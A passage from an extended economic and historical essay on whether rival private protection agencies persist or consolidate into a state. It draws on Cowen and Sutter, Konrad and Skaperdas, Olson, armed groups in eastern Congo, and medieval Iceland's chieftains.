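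An arbitrator can help keep both agencies in business by deciding which should give way in each case. But the agencies need to agree on who may arbitrate, which rules apply, who belongs to the arrangement and what happens to a member that ignores a ruling. They have to keep revisiting these agreements because arbitrators retire and new agencies appear. Cowen and Sutter argued that agencies able to do all this are organised well enough to shut out a newcomer.

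They called the newcomer Young Guns. The network votes not to admit it and forbids members to arbitrate with it. Young Guns must then fight or give way in every dispute, so either its costs are very high or the protection it sells is very poor. A member might prefer to avoid the trouble by quietly making a deal with Young Guns, but the network can threaten to expel any member that does.

The numbers in the price-fixing table can also show the effect of expulsion if the agreement is now to refuse Young Guns. An expelled agency must fight over its disputes instead of arbitrating them, which in the arbitration table reduces its profit from 10 to 2, a loss of 8. Able's profits are then as follows.

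| Able's choice | Others refuse Young Guns but expel nobody | Others refuse Young Guns and expel members who deal with it | Others arbitrate with Young Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse Young Guns | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Arbitrate with Young Guns | 18 | 10 | 10 |

Without expulsion, Able does better by making the deal. With expulsion, the deal brings in 10 instead of 18, so Able refuses. Expulsion thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, which makes shutting out newcomers self-enforcing, as arbitration is.

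The same threat could in principle keep prices high, but only if the network catches members who cheat. If it catches and expels a price-cutter with probability q, undercutting earns 18 − 8q on average, which is less than 15 only when q is above 3/8. Members can easily hide a discount, which is one reason Cowen and Sutter conceded that price-fixing might fail. It is much harder to hide a hearing before an arbitrator, particularly if the network also stops hiring arbitrators who take outsiders' cases.

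Expulsion also hurts the members who stay, because they must fight the agency they expelled. In a network of ten equal agencies, an agency expelled alone loses peaceful relations with all nine others, while each of them loses peaceful relations only with it. Using the numbers above, the expelled agency loses 8 and each remaining member loses about 0.9. If four agencies leave together and stay on good terms with each other, each of them loses about 5.3 and each of the six that remain loses about 3.6. The threat of expulsion is therefore strong against a single agency but much weaker against a large group, which is how the Suffolk Bank lost its clients.

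Cowen and Sutter also thought the network might offer Young Guns arbitration before a biased judge, who would award Young Guns just enough to prevent a fight. They noted that members could change each other's laws by threatening expulsion. If most agencies banned drugs, for example, they could threaten to expel one that did not. In Friedman's model, the agencies would bargain over such a difference, and the one whose clients cared more would pay to get its way.

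Their real-life example is the National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport. Colleges founded it in the early 1900s to make football less violent. It later limited what colleges could give their players, and in 1952 it approved penalties for colleges that paid them. A rival association did not stop this. The case shows that a body set up to write safety rules can become a cartel, though the banking cases show that a body set up to clear payments need not become one. All these cases come from a country where a government kept the peace, so they are weak evidence of what armed members would do.

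### Hanson's compromise

In *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) agreed with parts of both cases. He thought outlaws would probably lose customers without much organised action against them, and he saw reason to hope that protection was only a weak network industry. But he also thought that successful collusion would pay the agencies very well and could do everyone else enormous harm. Since the benefits of fully private law were not obviously large, even a small chance of such harm put most people off.

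He proposed treating law like other regulated industries. Private firms would police, judge and offer a choice of laws, and a central government would stop them from colluding. The government would also defend the country against invasion, which private firms would find especially hard and which requires forces similar to those needed to prevent collusion.

The difficulty is that a government able to break up a cartel of protectors has to be stronger than all of them together, and so could take over the rest of their business. Hanson answered that public opinion roughly limits what governments do, and that a government might keep to defence and antitrust if people regarded nothing else as legitimate. He added that if opinion always drifts towards larger government, fully private law would not be safe either, because customers would let their agencies become governments.

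That is fair, but it means he relies on the same restraint as Friedman, which is people's beliefs about who may use force. He also gives up the claim that competing protectors can last on their own, since agencies that a central government can overrule are closer to licensed security firms than to independent protectors.

### What each side should expect to find

If Friedman is right, the historical record should show that places without a state had many small protectors, with new ones setting up whenever the old ones overcharged or fought too much. It should also show that clients changed protectors without moving house, and that any courts the protectors shared kept hearing newcomers' cases. Friedman's 1979 study of medieval Iceland became a standard example for this side.

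If Cowen and Sutter are right, a market for protection should have either few protectors or a network of many who answer to one final judge, and newcomers should be unable to get a fair hearing. The Commission through which Sicilian mafia families dealt with each other is an obvious candidate for such a network. Caplan and Stringham cited merchant guilds as evidence that cooperation can be self-enforcing. Cowen and Sutter replied that merchants were tempted to break the guilds' boycotts and that guilds often went on to restrict entry.

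Cowen and Sutter also pointed out that governments now exist everywhere. This fits their view and Tilly's history of conquest equally well, since a king who conquers his neighbours does not need a cartel. How newcomers fared after protectors began to share a court, and before any outside ruler arrived, is better evidence. Cowen and Sutter expected a network to close gradually and did not say how long it would take, but a court that heard newcomers fairly for many generations would count heavily against them. If the established protectors used their court to decide who could be a protector, that would count against Friedman, even if there were still dozens of them.

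## The view that rival protectors persist and prey on their clients

Friedman and Nozick both describe clients who can leave their protector. Friedman argues that this makes protectors behave well, and Nozick that it lets one protector grow as clients abandon the losers. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) examines what happens when clients cannot leave. Its peasants live under whichever lord holds the land, as serfs did in much of the world for thousands of years. The lord takes whatever the peasants cannot keep from him. He may promise to take less, but they have no reason to believe him because no court could enforce the promise. Konrad and Skaperdas concluded that several lords would usually survive together and that the peasants would gain nothing from the competition.

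### Farmers, bandits and militias

The model begins with no organised protection. Each person chooses to be either a farmer or a bandit. A farmer spends a fraction x of his time guarding his crop and the rest growing it. In the simple version that Skaperdas later published, guarding for a fraction x of the time saves a share x of the crop, so the farmer ends up with

x(1 − x)

This is largest when x is one half. The farmer then grows half of what he could and keeps half of that, or 0.25 of his potential output. Bandits take the other 0.25. People change occupation until farming and robbery bring in the same income, which happens when there are as many bandits as farmers.

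Suppose a valley has 1,000 people, each able to grow one unit of food by farming full time. With 500 farmers and 500 bandits, the valley produces 250 units out of a possible 1,000. It loses 500 units because the bandits do not farm and another 250 because the farmers spend time on guard.

Protecting many farms together takes less labor per farm, because a watchman can warn a whole village about as easily as one household. In Skaperdas's model, if villagers give an average fraction y of their time to shared protection, they save an extra share √y of everyone's crop. Giving 4 percent of their time therefore saves an extra 20 percent of the crop, whereas a farmer guarding alone for that long would save only 4 percent.

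Farmers could get this benefit by forming a militia, but a farmer who serves in a militia of n members bears the whole cost of his service and gets only 1/n of the benefit. He stops serving once another hour would do him more good in his own field. With the square-root formula, this happens when

y = 1/(4n²)

If a village could make everyone serve, it would do best to require a quarter of each farmer's time, and each would end up with 0.39 units. With voluntary service, the same formulas give each farmer 0.35 in a group of two, 0.30 in a group of five and 0.27 in a group of ten. All exceed the 0.25 he gets alone, but the advantage shrinks as the group grows. Konrad and Skaperdas therefore expected self-governing groups to stay close to the smallest size at which shared protection works.

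This probably overstates how hard free riding is to control, since real villagers can fine or shame a neighbour who misses his turn on watch. But the difficulty comes as much from the lords as from small size.

### One lord and many lords

A lord can supply shared protection by hiring guards. If he has G guards for P farmers, bandits are kept away from a share

x + √(G/P)

of each crop. The farmer, however, still has to protect his crop from the lord. If the lord is no better at taking crops than the bandits were, the farmer does what he did before, and spends half his time on guard and keeps 0.25.

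The lord does best with one guard for every four farmers, which is just enough to stop all banditry. The valley then has 800 farmers and 200 guards and produces 400 units. The farmers keep 200 of these. The lord has to pay each guard as much as a farmer earns, which costs him 50 in total. He keeps the remaining 150, which equals the increase in output.

Other people would like those 150 units. Suppose that R lords divide the valley and that lord i hires Wᵢ warriors to fight the others. The number of farmers he controls is

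Pᵢ = P × Wᵢᵐ / (W₁ᵐ + W₂ᵐ + … + Wᴿᵐ)

This is Tullock's formula for more than two sides, with shares of the farmers in place of chances of winning, and m again stands for decisiveness. Each lord hires warriors to take farmers from his rivals. They all end up with equal armies and equal shares of the farmers, but they could have had the same shares without any warriors. Each new lord increases the total number of warriors, which leaves fewer people to farm.

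Lords keep arriving until they earn no more than farmers. At that point each of the valley's 1,000 people gets 0.25, so total output must be 250, which takes 500 farmers. The farmers need 125 guards, and the remaining 375 people are warriors. The table leaves out the few lords.

| | No organised protection | One lord | Many lords, after free entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 500 | 800 | 500 |
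| Bandits | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Guards | 0 | 200 | 125 |
| Warriors | 0 | 0 | 375 |
| Total output | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| Kept by each farmer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lords' total profit | none | 150 | about 0 |

Konrad and Skaperdas described a "tragedy of coercion" in which shared protection gets rid of the bandits, but the lords then spend everything it saves on fighting each other.

The table also shows why a self-governing village would have trouble next to these lords. The lords have three warriors for every four farmers. If the village had to match that ratio to stay independent, its members would spend three quarters of their time on defence. Even if nobody stole from them, they could grow at most 0.25 units each, the same amount a lord's peasants keep. Even assuming that every villager did his full share of the fighting, Konrad and Skaperdas found no example in which such a village could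 last.

They did not claim to have ruled it out, and Skaperdas suggested two kinds of exception. The Italian city-states of the later Middle Ages were richer than their neighbours and could afford to defend themselves despite their small size. The Greek city-states may have survived while armies were less effective, before the Macedonian phalanx and the Roman legion. The model also leaves out alliances, which threatened villages would probably try first.

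### Why no lord wins outright

Nozick's agencies also fight, but he expected most of them to disappear. Konrad and Skaperdas reach a different result mainly because they assume that a lord with a smaller army gets fewer farmers but is never eliminated, and that a newcomer can always set up. Neither was true in the earlier example of two agencies, where one always ended with everything. The lords' survival is therefore partly built into the model. Both versions of the model also keep decisiveness at 1 or below. Within that range, higher decisiveness reduces the number of lords, because they all have to hire more warriors and fewer can recover the cost of setting up.

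Skaperdas acknowledged that the lords in his model divide the valley only once. In a real war, the winner can use the captured land to pay for the next war, and the loser may be gone for good. Rulers who care about the future may then fight harder, because they have more to win or lose. Skaperdas also thought that societies could not bear such waste for long, so he did not expect the outcome he described to be permanent.

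Rival lords can end their conflict by agreement. Skaperdas gives the example of late medieval Genoa, where the leading clans fought for decades before agreeing to hire an outsider each year, called the podestà, to keep order. He had enough power to do this but too little to help one clan defeat the others, and the arrangement seems to have worked for some decades. Lords who trust such an arrangement can dismiss some of their warriors and keep the savings. They also gain by acting together to keep newcomers out, which brings them close to the cartel that Cowen feared. Skaperdas added that if one lord would receive the largest share under a peace, he would have the most reason to pay for it and could end up as king.

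So this view predicts many protectors only as long as newcomers can enter and the existing lords cannot make a lasting peace.

### Olson's stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson took a more favorable view of the single ruler. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) contrasts roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, with a stationary bandit, who settles there and monopolizes theft by collecting a regular tax. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it, and people who expect to lose everything stop producing. A stationary bandit wants a harvest to tax next year, so he leaves the farmers enough to make planting worthwhile. He may even spend money on keeping the peace, since this makes the harvest bigger. Olson argued that both the stationary bandit and the farmers could be better off.

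The argument depends on how long the ruler expects to stay. Suppose an ox worth 10 coins brings in 2 coins of tax a year. A ruler who expects to last ten years will collect 20 coins if he leaves the ox with its owner. If he expects to last only three years, he will collect 6, so he gains more by seizing the ox now. A monopolist who fears overthrow can therefore behave much like a roving bandit.

Olson agrees with Konrad and Skaperdas that uncoordinated theft is very wasteful and that one ruler can raise output. They disagree about who gets the increase. In Olson's later work with Martin McGuire, the ruler sets a tax rate and people decide how much to produce. Konrad and Skaperdas objected that the ruler could take more than he announced. In their model, farmers expect this and keep guarding their crops against him, so they are no better off under one lord than with no organised protection.

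The farmers may even be worse off. In another of Skaperdas's examples, the ruler is better than bandits at taking crops, and a farmer who guards for a fraction x of his time keeps only x² of his crop from the ruler. Each farmer now guards for two thirds of his time and ends up with about 0.15 units. The valley's output is 300 instead of 400, but the ruler's profit rises from 150 to about 152. He would not commit to a lower tax even if he could. Konrad and Skaperdas add that if such a ruler also needs a staff of more than a sixth of the population, output can fall below the 250 units that the valley produced with no ruler.

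In the 2006 Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?*, Tyler Cowen raised a different doubt. He pointed out that much of Olson's argument assumes the settled ruler wants to maximise his profit, and he named Stalin and Mao as stationary bandits. Their treatment of farmers is hard to explain as an attempt to collect more tax over the long run.

### Many protectors and well-served clients

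In the valley, going from one lord to many reduces output by 150 units but doesn't change what any farmer keeps. We therefore can't infer how the farmers are doing from the number of lords, or the number of lords from what the farmers keep. Whether a market keeps several protectors and whether it serves its clients well need separate evidence. If several protectors survive for centuries, this counts against Nozick's prediction, but it doesn't show that Friedman was right about how they would treat people. Similarly, clients' misery is not evidence that the market is about to consolidate.

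How we measure welfare also matters. El Salvador's gang pact raised payments but reduced killings. The model cannot produce the higher payments, because its farmers pay the same whether the lords fight or not. It also counts fighting only as lost working time. A fair comparison would include what clients pay, what they have left and how likely they are to be killed.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

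These theories are hard to test because armed groups seldom keep records that outsiders can study. The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra found a way to test them in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas and militias, foreign-backed groups and army units collected their own taxes. In *On the Origins of the State* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2020), he used sudden changes in the world prices of two minerals to see where such groups settled.

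His surveyors reconstructed the history of 239 villages and 411 nearby mining sites, year by year from 1995. They spent a week in each village, where they trained elders and others who knew its past to compile its history, and interviewed six to eight households in private, then compared the accounts. They counted an armed group as a stationary bandit if it held a monopoly of violence in a place, usually for at least six months.

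Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner digs about 20 kilograms a day, and carriers take it out in sacks along paths where anyone who sets up a roadblock can tax it. A gold miner finds at most ten grams a day and can hide or even swallow it. In 2000, demand linked to Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose later, mostly after 2006. Armed groups in particular Congolese villages had little influence on either price, so Sánchez de la Sierra could compare how places with and without each mineral changed as its price moved.

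The table gives estimates from the manuscript of the article, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018). Each is the change in probability, in percentage points, when the mineral's US price rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on the logarithmic scale he used).

| | Coltan price, in coltan areas | Gold price, in gold areas |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the village or its mines | +20 | no clear change |
| One armed group controls the mine | +7 | no clear change |
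| Armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +6 | no clear change |
| One armed group controls the village | no clear change | +12 |
| Armed group provides security in the village | no clear change | +15 |

When coltan became more valuable, armed groups took over the mines, mostly near the airstrips from which traders flew the ore out. When gold became more valuable, they instead took over the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money. They also sold permits to work at gold mines, since they could count miners more easily than they could find the gold. This fits the idea that protectors settle where they can see and tax something valuable, since high value alone was not enough to make them take over the gold mines.

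The groups got their monopolies by fighting. In 2000, the share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas. According to the surveyors, almost all the attacks by outside groups on mines during the coltan boom were conquests. The groups resemble Konrad and Skaperdas's lords much more than Nozick's agencies, which grow because clients join them.

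The results for welfare are more favourable to Olson. Sánchez de la Sierra built an index from cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive there) and the number of people moving into a village. The index was about 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled the village and 0.32 higher when an army unit did. Groups from outside the area brought no clear improvement. He also used the 2003 peace agreement, which made many groups leave, to separate a militia's effect from the advantages of the places it chose. The estimated benefit from militias was then larger, but most of it came from people moving in, and cattle purchases hardly changed. The migration suggests that some people could choose where to live, unlike the peasants in the model.

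One member of an armed group told him that looting a mine shows people you do not mean to stay, while settling there means earning their trust. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues later found, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, that after a military operation stopped rebels from taxing certain citizens, the rebels plundered them instead. Olson's argument about short-lived rulers predicts this.

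The main weakness of the Congo data is that they rely on memory. The surveyors worked between 2012 and 2015, at least twelve years after the boom they were asking about. Sánchez de la Sierra found people's recollections of local prices so unreliable that he used American prices for his main estimates. The boom also happened during a war that drew in nine foreign armies, and some of the groups that seized mines had backing that an ordinary local protector would lack.

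The study also measures monopoly one mine or village at a time, so a higher price could produce more local monopolies whether the number of armed groups in the whole region was rising or falling. Some groups grew large. One militia, the NDC-R, controlled 108 villages in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults. It took censuses, ran courts and charged businesses a 10 percent turnover tax, a rate it chose to compete with the government's. But 132 armed groups were active in eastern Congo that year, so the region was still far from having a single provider, partly because new groups formed. Henn and colleagues found that new rebel groups appeared when the government negotiated with rebels instead of attacking them.

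## Iceland: whether farmers could really leave a chieftain

Medieval Icelandic law let farmers change protectors without moving, whereas people in eastern Congo could sometimes switch armed groups by moving to another village. David Friedman introduced the Icelandic case to economists in a 1979 article, *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law*. He wrote that Iceland's institutions "might almost have been invented by a mad economist" to test how much of a government's work markets could do. Iceland comes close to the competition he described in *The Machinery of Freedom*, provided that farmers could leave their chieftains in practice.

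### Courts without police

Around 930 the settlers of Iceland, most of them from Norway, founded the Althing, a general assembly that met for two weeks each June. Every goði had to attend with some of his thingmen, the farmers attached to him. The goðar sat in a law council that made and amended the law. The only public official, the Lawspeaker, recited a third of the law each summer but had no power to enforce it.

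Kerekes and Williamson, in *Discovering Law*, describe how the courts worked. At each local assembly, three chieftains each appointed twelve farmers as judges. Cases too serious or too difficult for a local assembly went to the Althing, which from about 965 had a court for each quarter of the country. A verdict in a quarter court needed the agreement of 31 of the 36 judges. If fewer agreed, the case went to the Fifth Court, which dated from about 1005 and decided by simple majority.

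The legal scholar Włodzimierz Gogłoza (2020), in *Adjudication of Disputes in the Icelandic Commonwealth*, reconstructs the procedure for prosecuting a wounding from the surviving law books. The wounded man had to tell the five nearest uninvolved householders before the third sunrise after the fight. If the offence was punishable by outlawry, he went to his attacker's home at least a month before the Althing and summoned him in front of two witnesses. At the assembly he announced the charge by the Law Rock. If no witness could testify to what had happened, a panel of nine neighbours said whether they believed the accused was guilty. The judges decided only whether the accused was guilty, because the law fixed the penalty.

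The penalty was a fine or outlawry. A lesser outlaw had to leave the country for three years. Anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty, and nobody was allowed to shelter him or help him leave. Both kinds of outlaw lost their property. But the court sent nobody to seize the property or hunt the man down. The winner of the case had to do this himself, with whatever help he could get from his relatives, his friends and his chieftain.

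Because the courts had no force of their own, the chieftains remained independent by the test applied earlier to Nozick's common court, and judgments were hard to carry out against anyone powerful. The historian Jón Viðar Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, found that chieftains used the courts mainly to put pressure on opponents and settled almost all major disputes by arbitration. The two sides chose arbitrators and shook hands on an agreement to accept their decision. The arbitrators could award compensation, but they could impose outlawry or take away land or a chieftaincy only if both sides had agreed to this beforehand.

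The most famous arbitration settled the country's religion. At the Althing of 999 or 1000, Christians and heathens declared they would live under separate laws. They then agreed to let the Lawspeaker, Þorgeirr, decide for everyone. Þorgeirr, himself a heathen, considered the matter for a day and a night and chose Christianity, but he let people go on eating horse meat and abandoning unwanted infants.

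### A quarrel between two chieftains

Sigurðsson follows one quarrel through nearly all of these procedures. Around 1157 the sister of the chieftain Einarr Þorgilsson had a child, and Einarr accused another chieftain, Þorvarðr, of being the father. Þorvarðr denied it and offered to carry a red-hot iron to prove his innocence. A bishop judged that he had passed the ordeal and fined Einarr.

Einarr later learned that Þorvarðr was the father after all, and that Þorvarðr's relative by marriage, the chieftain Hvamm-Sturla, had known all along. Einarr took the matter to the Althing. Mediation failed and the case went to court. Sturla brought his own case against Einarr for never paying the bishop's fine. The courts sentenced both men to three years' exile.

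Neither seems to have gone. They seized each other's property instead. The next summer, on his way to the Althing, Einarr looted Sturla's farm and set fire to it. The same bishop arbitrated, and this time Sturla was dissatisfied. The quarrel went on until 1171, when Sturla defeated Einarr in battle. Their friends then persuaded them to accept a decision from Jón Loptsson and Gizurr Hallsson, the two most powerful chieftains in Iceland. Einarr and Sturla reconciled in 1172.

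This dispute took unusually long to settle, since most ended within weeks or months, according to Sigurðsson. But it is a useful case because both sides won in court and neither could make the other obey. Peace came when both sides had friends who wanted it and the arbitrators were too powerful to ignore.

Sturla met Jón Loptsson again around 1180, after the wife of the chieftain Páll Sölvason tried to gouge out Sturla's eye and cut his face. Páll let Sturla name his own compensation. Someone given this honour was supposed to ask for a modest sum, but Sturla asked for the value of 240 cows. Páll turned to Jón, who made Sturla lower his demand, then took Sturla's son as a foster child and gave Sturla presents. The final payment was the value of 30 cows.

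### Friedman's reading

Friedman saw the chieftains as running a business. A goðorð (chieftaincy) was private property, which the owner could sell, share, give away or leave to his heirs. It was worth little without followers, and in some of the sagas (prose narratives about Icelandic families and feuds), chieftains lose support and have to give up or sell their position.

A chieftaincy was an unusual kind of property, however, because its holder could lose it, like a licence, for neglecting a duty. Under the law code, a chieftain who arrived late at the Althing without good reason had to pay a fine and forfeit his chieftaincy (extracts in Canadian Mysteries' *Laws of Early Iceland, Grágás*).

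The law also limited the number of chieftaincies to 36 at first and 39 from about 965. Nine more men had seats on the law council but could not lead a local assembly. A newcomer could therefore buy a chieftaincy, or a share in one, but could not found a new one as Friedman's Murbard could. This counts somewhat against Friedman, since the chieftains sat on the council that made the law. But the option of buying a share made entry easier than it would have been if only whole chieftaincies were for sale.

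Farmers renewed their tie to a chieftain every year, and either side could end it by declaring so in front of witnesses. Neighbouring farmers might follow rival chieftains. Kerekes and Williamson cite the historian Jesse Byock, who thought that farmers and chieftains "had many choices". Each chieftain held an autumn meeting after the summer's disputes, where the group counted its members and noted who had defected, which suggests that some farmers did leave.

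Friedman also argued that private enforcement need not leave weak people defenceless, because a victim could hand his claim to someone stronger, who prosecuted the case and might keep the compensation. Suppose a poor farmer has a claim worth ten cows but only one chance in ten of collecting it, while a chieftain would collect it eight times out of ten. On average the claim is worth one cow to the farmer and eight to the chieftain. Ignoring the cost of pursuing the claim, both are better off if the farmer sells it for between one and eight cows.

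The transfer also helps to deter the offender, who now expects to lose eight cows instead of one, however little the farmer gets. Gogłoza found that the stronger party almost always dictated the terms, and that some victims handed over their claims under threat of violence. Transfers could therefore discourage attacks on the poor while doing much less to compensate them.

The law did give the victim some protection. Someone who took over a claim and failed to prosecute it through his own fault faced three years' exile. He also could not pass the claim on unless he fell ill or was injured on the way to the assembly or during it. Kerekes and Williamson call claims "tradable commodities", but this rule must have kept any market in them small.

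### How far choice reached

*Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order* (Gogłoza, 2018) makes the most detailed objection to Friedman's followers. Gogłoza accepts that the law let farmers choose their chieftain, but shows from the law code that most Icelanders did not qualify as farmers. To choose a chieftain, a man had to own or rent a farm, and a tenant also needed his own dairy herd. Everyone else in the household followed the household head's chieftain.

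Iceland had 4,560 farmers with full rights in the early twelfth century, according to an Icelandic count. They made up 7.6 percent of the population, which historians estimate at about 60,000. The share of people who could choose a chieftain was probably somewhat higher, because choosing one required less wealth than having full rights. A farmer with full rights needed at least one debt-free cow, or something of equal value, for each member of his household. The population estimate also includes children, who would not choose a protector under any system.

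Servants had an indirect choice. During a few days in late May each year, they could agree to join a different household, whose master might follow a different chieftain. But unlike the clients Friedman describes, they had to move house to do this. Leaving without another master was dangerous, because people who could work but had no fixed home risked outlawry, and others could castrate or even kill them without legal consequences. Slaves had no choice. Lifelong slavery probably disappeared by the middle of the eleventh century, but people who could not pay their debts might still have to work as bondsmen.

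It is less clear how freely tenants could leave. If a chieftain owned your farm, and perhaps your cattle too, leaving him was risky even though the law allowed it. The archaeologist Orri Vésteinsson put the number of leased farms at 2,500 in the twelfth century and thought that tenants were "not politically free in anything but the most technical sense". Sigurðsson, whose view Gogłoza also reports, thought that tenants were fairly independent and that even in the thirteenth century there was at most one for every four farmers who owned their land. If Vésteinsson is right, economic pressure may have kept a large part of the farming class from using their legal right to leave.

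A farmer also normally had to pick a chieftain from his own quarter of the country. A chieftain needed the law council's permission to accept a follower from another quarter. The northern quarter had twelve chieftaincies, and the other three had nine each.

The quarters came from an attempt to make the courts fairer. According to *The Book of Icelanders*, by the priest Ari Þorgilsson (2023 translation), some men burned a farmer, Þorkell Blund-Ketilsson, in his house. Þórðr gellir, a chieftain whose niece had married the farmer's son, took up the case. The law required a trial at the nearest assembly, which was in the opposing chieftain's district, and a battle broke out there. The two sides fought again at the Althing before one of the burners, Hænsa-Þórir, was convicted and killed. Þórðr then complained about having to seek justice at an unfamiliar assembly, and the Icelanders divided the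 country into quarters with their own courts.

A landowner of some means probably could leave his chieftain, at least until the number of independent chieftains fell to about seven in the thirteenth century. He had far more choice than El Salvador's lorry drivers. His ability to leave may also have helped people who could not choose a chieftain, since a chieftain who mistreated a farmer's servants risked losing the farmer. But the farmer had less reason to leave over a wrong done to a servant than over one done to himself. Chieftains also cared most about the support of the richest tenth of farmers, who would have numbered about 450.

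Why farmers left a chieftain matters as much as whether they could. According to Sigurðsson, a chieftain had a duty to support his followers in disputes, and the merits of the case were secondary. Winning brought a chieftain more followers, while refusing to help made him look unreliable to everyone else. In Friedman's story of the stolen television, Dawn steps aside once the arbitrator finds its client guilty. An Icelandic chieftain who did the same had more to lose. Competition among chieftains rewarded strength, as Nozick predicted, although arbitration often let the weaker side withdraw without disgrace.

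The freedom to leave seems to have held down the price of protection. Chieftains collected a fee from farmers who did not travel to the Althing to cover the costs of those who did, and farmers paid trivial sums for a chieftain's services. Research cited by the economists Geloso and Leeson, who compared living standards in Iceland and elsewhere, found that chieftains were not much richer than their followers until around the conversion to Christianity. This finding is hard to reconcile with Konrad and Skaperdas's lords, who leave farmers no better off than they would be among bandits. However, archaeologists have found large differences in wealth from the settlement period onwards. A typical longhouse had a floor of 40 to 80 square metres, while the largest known had 276. Chieftains may have charged little for protection and taken more as landlords.

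### Law books and sagas

Nearly everything known about these rights comes from texts that Icelanders wrote long after the events or near the end of the system. Nobody wrote down the earliest laws. The Althing decided to put the law in a book only in 1117 (Pedersen 1999). The surviving manuscripts of the law code, Grágás, are private compilations from about 1260 to 1280, when Iceland was passing under Norwegian rule. Some scholars suspect that parts of them record what their editors hoped the new king would enact, so a rule's presence in Grágás does not prove that anyone followed it in 1050.

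The sagas about the tenth and early eleventh centuries date from the thirteenth century or later, and they describe simpler court procedures than Grágás does. The law may have changed in between, or the storytellers may have simplified it. The sagas about the twelfth and thirteenth centuries were written much closer to the events, but many describe a time when powerful men openly ignored the courts. The sagas also show people breaking written rules. Grágás let each side bring at most ten supporters to a court hearing, but litigants in the sagas routinely brought more.

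Ari's book is more reliable. He wrote it around 1125 and named his informants, including his foster father, a bishop's son. But he says little about ordinary farmers. The sources therefore show that farmers had a right to leave and that some used it, but not how many did so in a typical year.

### Killings and living standards

Friedman used a count based on the sagas of the time to estimate how violent Iceland was in its worst period. By that count, about 350 people were killed in battle or executed between 1208 and 1260, in a population of about 70,000. That is nearly seven deaths a year, or about 10 per 100,000 people, roughly the US murder rate when he wrote.

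The count includes only deaths that someone thought worth recording. Saga writers took most interest in chieftains and larger farmers, so a servant killed in a private quarrel could easily be missing. The comparison also makes Iceland look more peaceful, because the United States in the 1970s was violent for a rich country. A medieval kingdom would be a fairer standard. The figure comes from decades when the courts were failing, so it is weak evidence of how well they had worked before. Byock thought that pitched battles with heavy casualties were almost unknown in Iceland until the mid-thirteenth century. If he is right, the earlier rate was probably lower.

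Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?* (2020), asked whether Icelanders lived worse than medieval Europeans who had governments. They first compared heights estimated from skeletons, since better-fed people grow taller. Most of the Icelandic averages lie between 172 and 175 centimetres, compared with 170 to 173 in Norway, 167 to 172 in England and 173 to 176 in Sweden. The samples are tiny. The highest of these Icelandic averages comes from six skeletons, which date from anywhere between the twelfth and sixteenth centuries, so some of these people may have lived under the Norwegian crown.

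They then compared what a year's wages would buy in thirteenth-century Iceland and England, after deducting the quarter to half of farm output that English peasants owed their lords.

| | English worker, after dues | Icelandic worker |
|---|---|---|
| Beef | 498–747 lb | 739 lb |
| Wool | 56–83 lb | 142 lb |
| Butter | 135–202 lb | 106 lb |
| Cheese | 260–390 lb | 106 lb |
| Tallow | 110–165 lb | 106 lb |
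| Dried fish | 160–240 fish | 319 fish |

Geloso and Leeson thought the result ambiguous but, if anything, favourable to Iceland, which seems generous. They based the Icelandic wage on an estimate of how much cloth a woman could weave, and raised it by a third because English men earned a third more than English women. They calculated the price of beef by assuming that an Icelandic cow yielded 750 pounds of meat, a figure from nineteenth-century Canada. If medieval cows yielded half as much, the Icelander could buy only about 370 pounds of beef, and the Englishman would be ahead on four of the six goods.

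The deduction for dues is also doubtful. A landless hired worker may have owed a lord much less than a peasant did, and Icelandic tenants paid rent, which the comparison leaves out. Without the deduction, the Englishman is ahead on beef, butter, cheese and tallow, and equal on fish.

Population is the weakest of Geloso and Leeson's three measures. By their figures, Iceland grew from 30,000 people in 925 to 70,000 in 1100, but a newly settled country would grow quickly under almost any institutions. Its population then stopped growing for a century, while those of the British Isles, France and Germany grew by 29 to 50 percent. They suggest, plausibly, that Iceland was too remote to benefit from the expansion of European trade.

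The skeletons are the best of this evidence, and they make it unlikely that Icelanders were much worse fed than their neighbours. They cannot show whether competition between chieftains affected how well Icelanders ate. Icelanders were unusually equal, and Geloso and Leeson point out that sharing the same amount of food more evenly would raise average height even if the country were no richer.

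## Iceland: why a few families came to hold every chieftaincy

The Icelandic law code still let farmers change chieftains in the thirteenth century, but by then most of them had no other chieftain nearby. A few families had taken control of whole districts, and by the late 1250s three men held every chieftaincy in the country. Historians disagree about when this consolidation began, which makes it harder to say what caused it.

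### Counting the chieftaincies

*History*, Antonsson's survey of Iceland up to 1400, describes a disagreement over how many chieftaincies there were. The law code allows for 39, but the sagas about early Iceland name considerably more. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson used these sagas to estimate that there were 50 to 60 chieftaincies until the middle of the eleventh century, and that the number then fell until about 1220. Gunnar Karlsson replied in 2004 that the legal 36 to 39 had existed in practice for most of the period, and he doubted that historians could use these sagas to trace political change.

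Neither man had early evidence, because the sagas and the surviving law books are both late. A storyteller could easily have called a powerful farmer a chieftain, which would inflate Sigurðsson's number. But the law code could just as easily have described a neater system than the one that existed.

Several men could share one chieftaincy and each call himself a goði (chieftain). Byock (2022), in *Viking Age Iceland*, thinks there were perhaps twice as many chieftains as chieftaincies in the early centuries, or more.

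Historians agree much more about the end of the process. By the beginning of the thirteenth century, a handful of families held most of the chieftaincies. According to Seshat, a database of past societies, the first lordship with fixed borders may date from the late eleventh century, the change was fastest around 1200, and lordships covered most of Iceland by 1220. Sigurðsson counts about seven chieftains after 1220.

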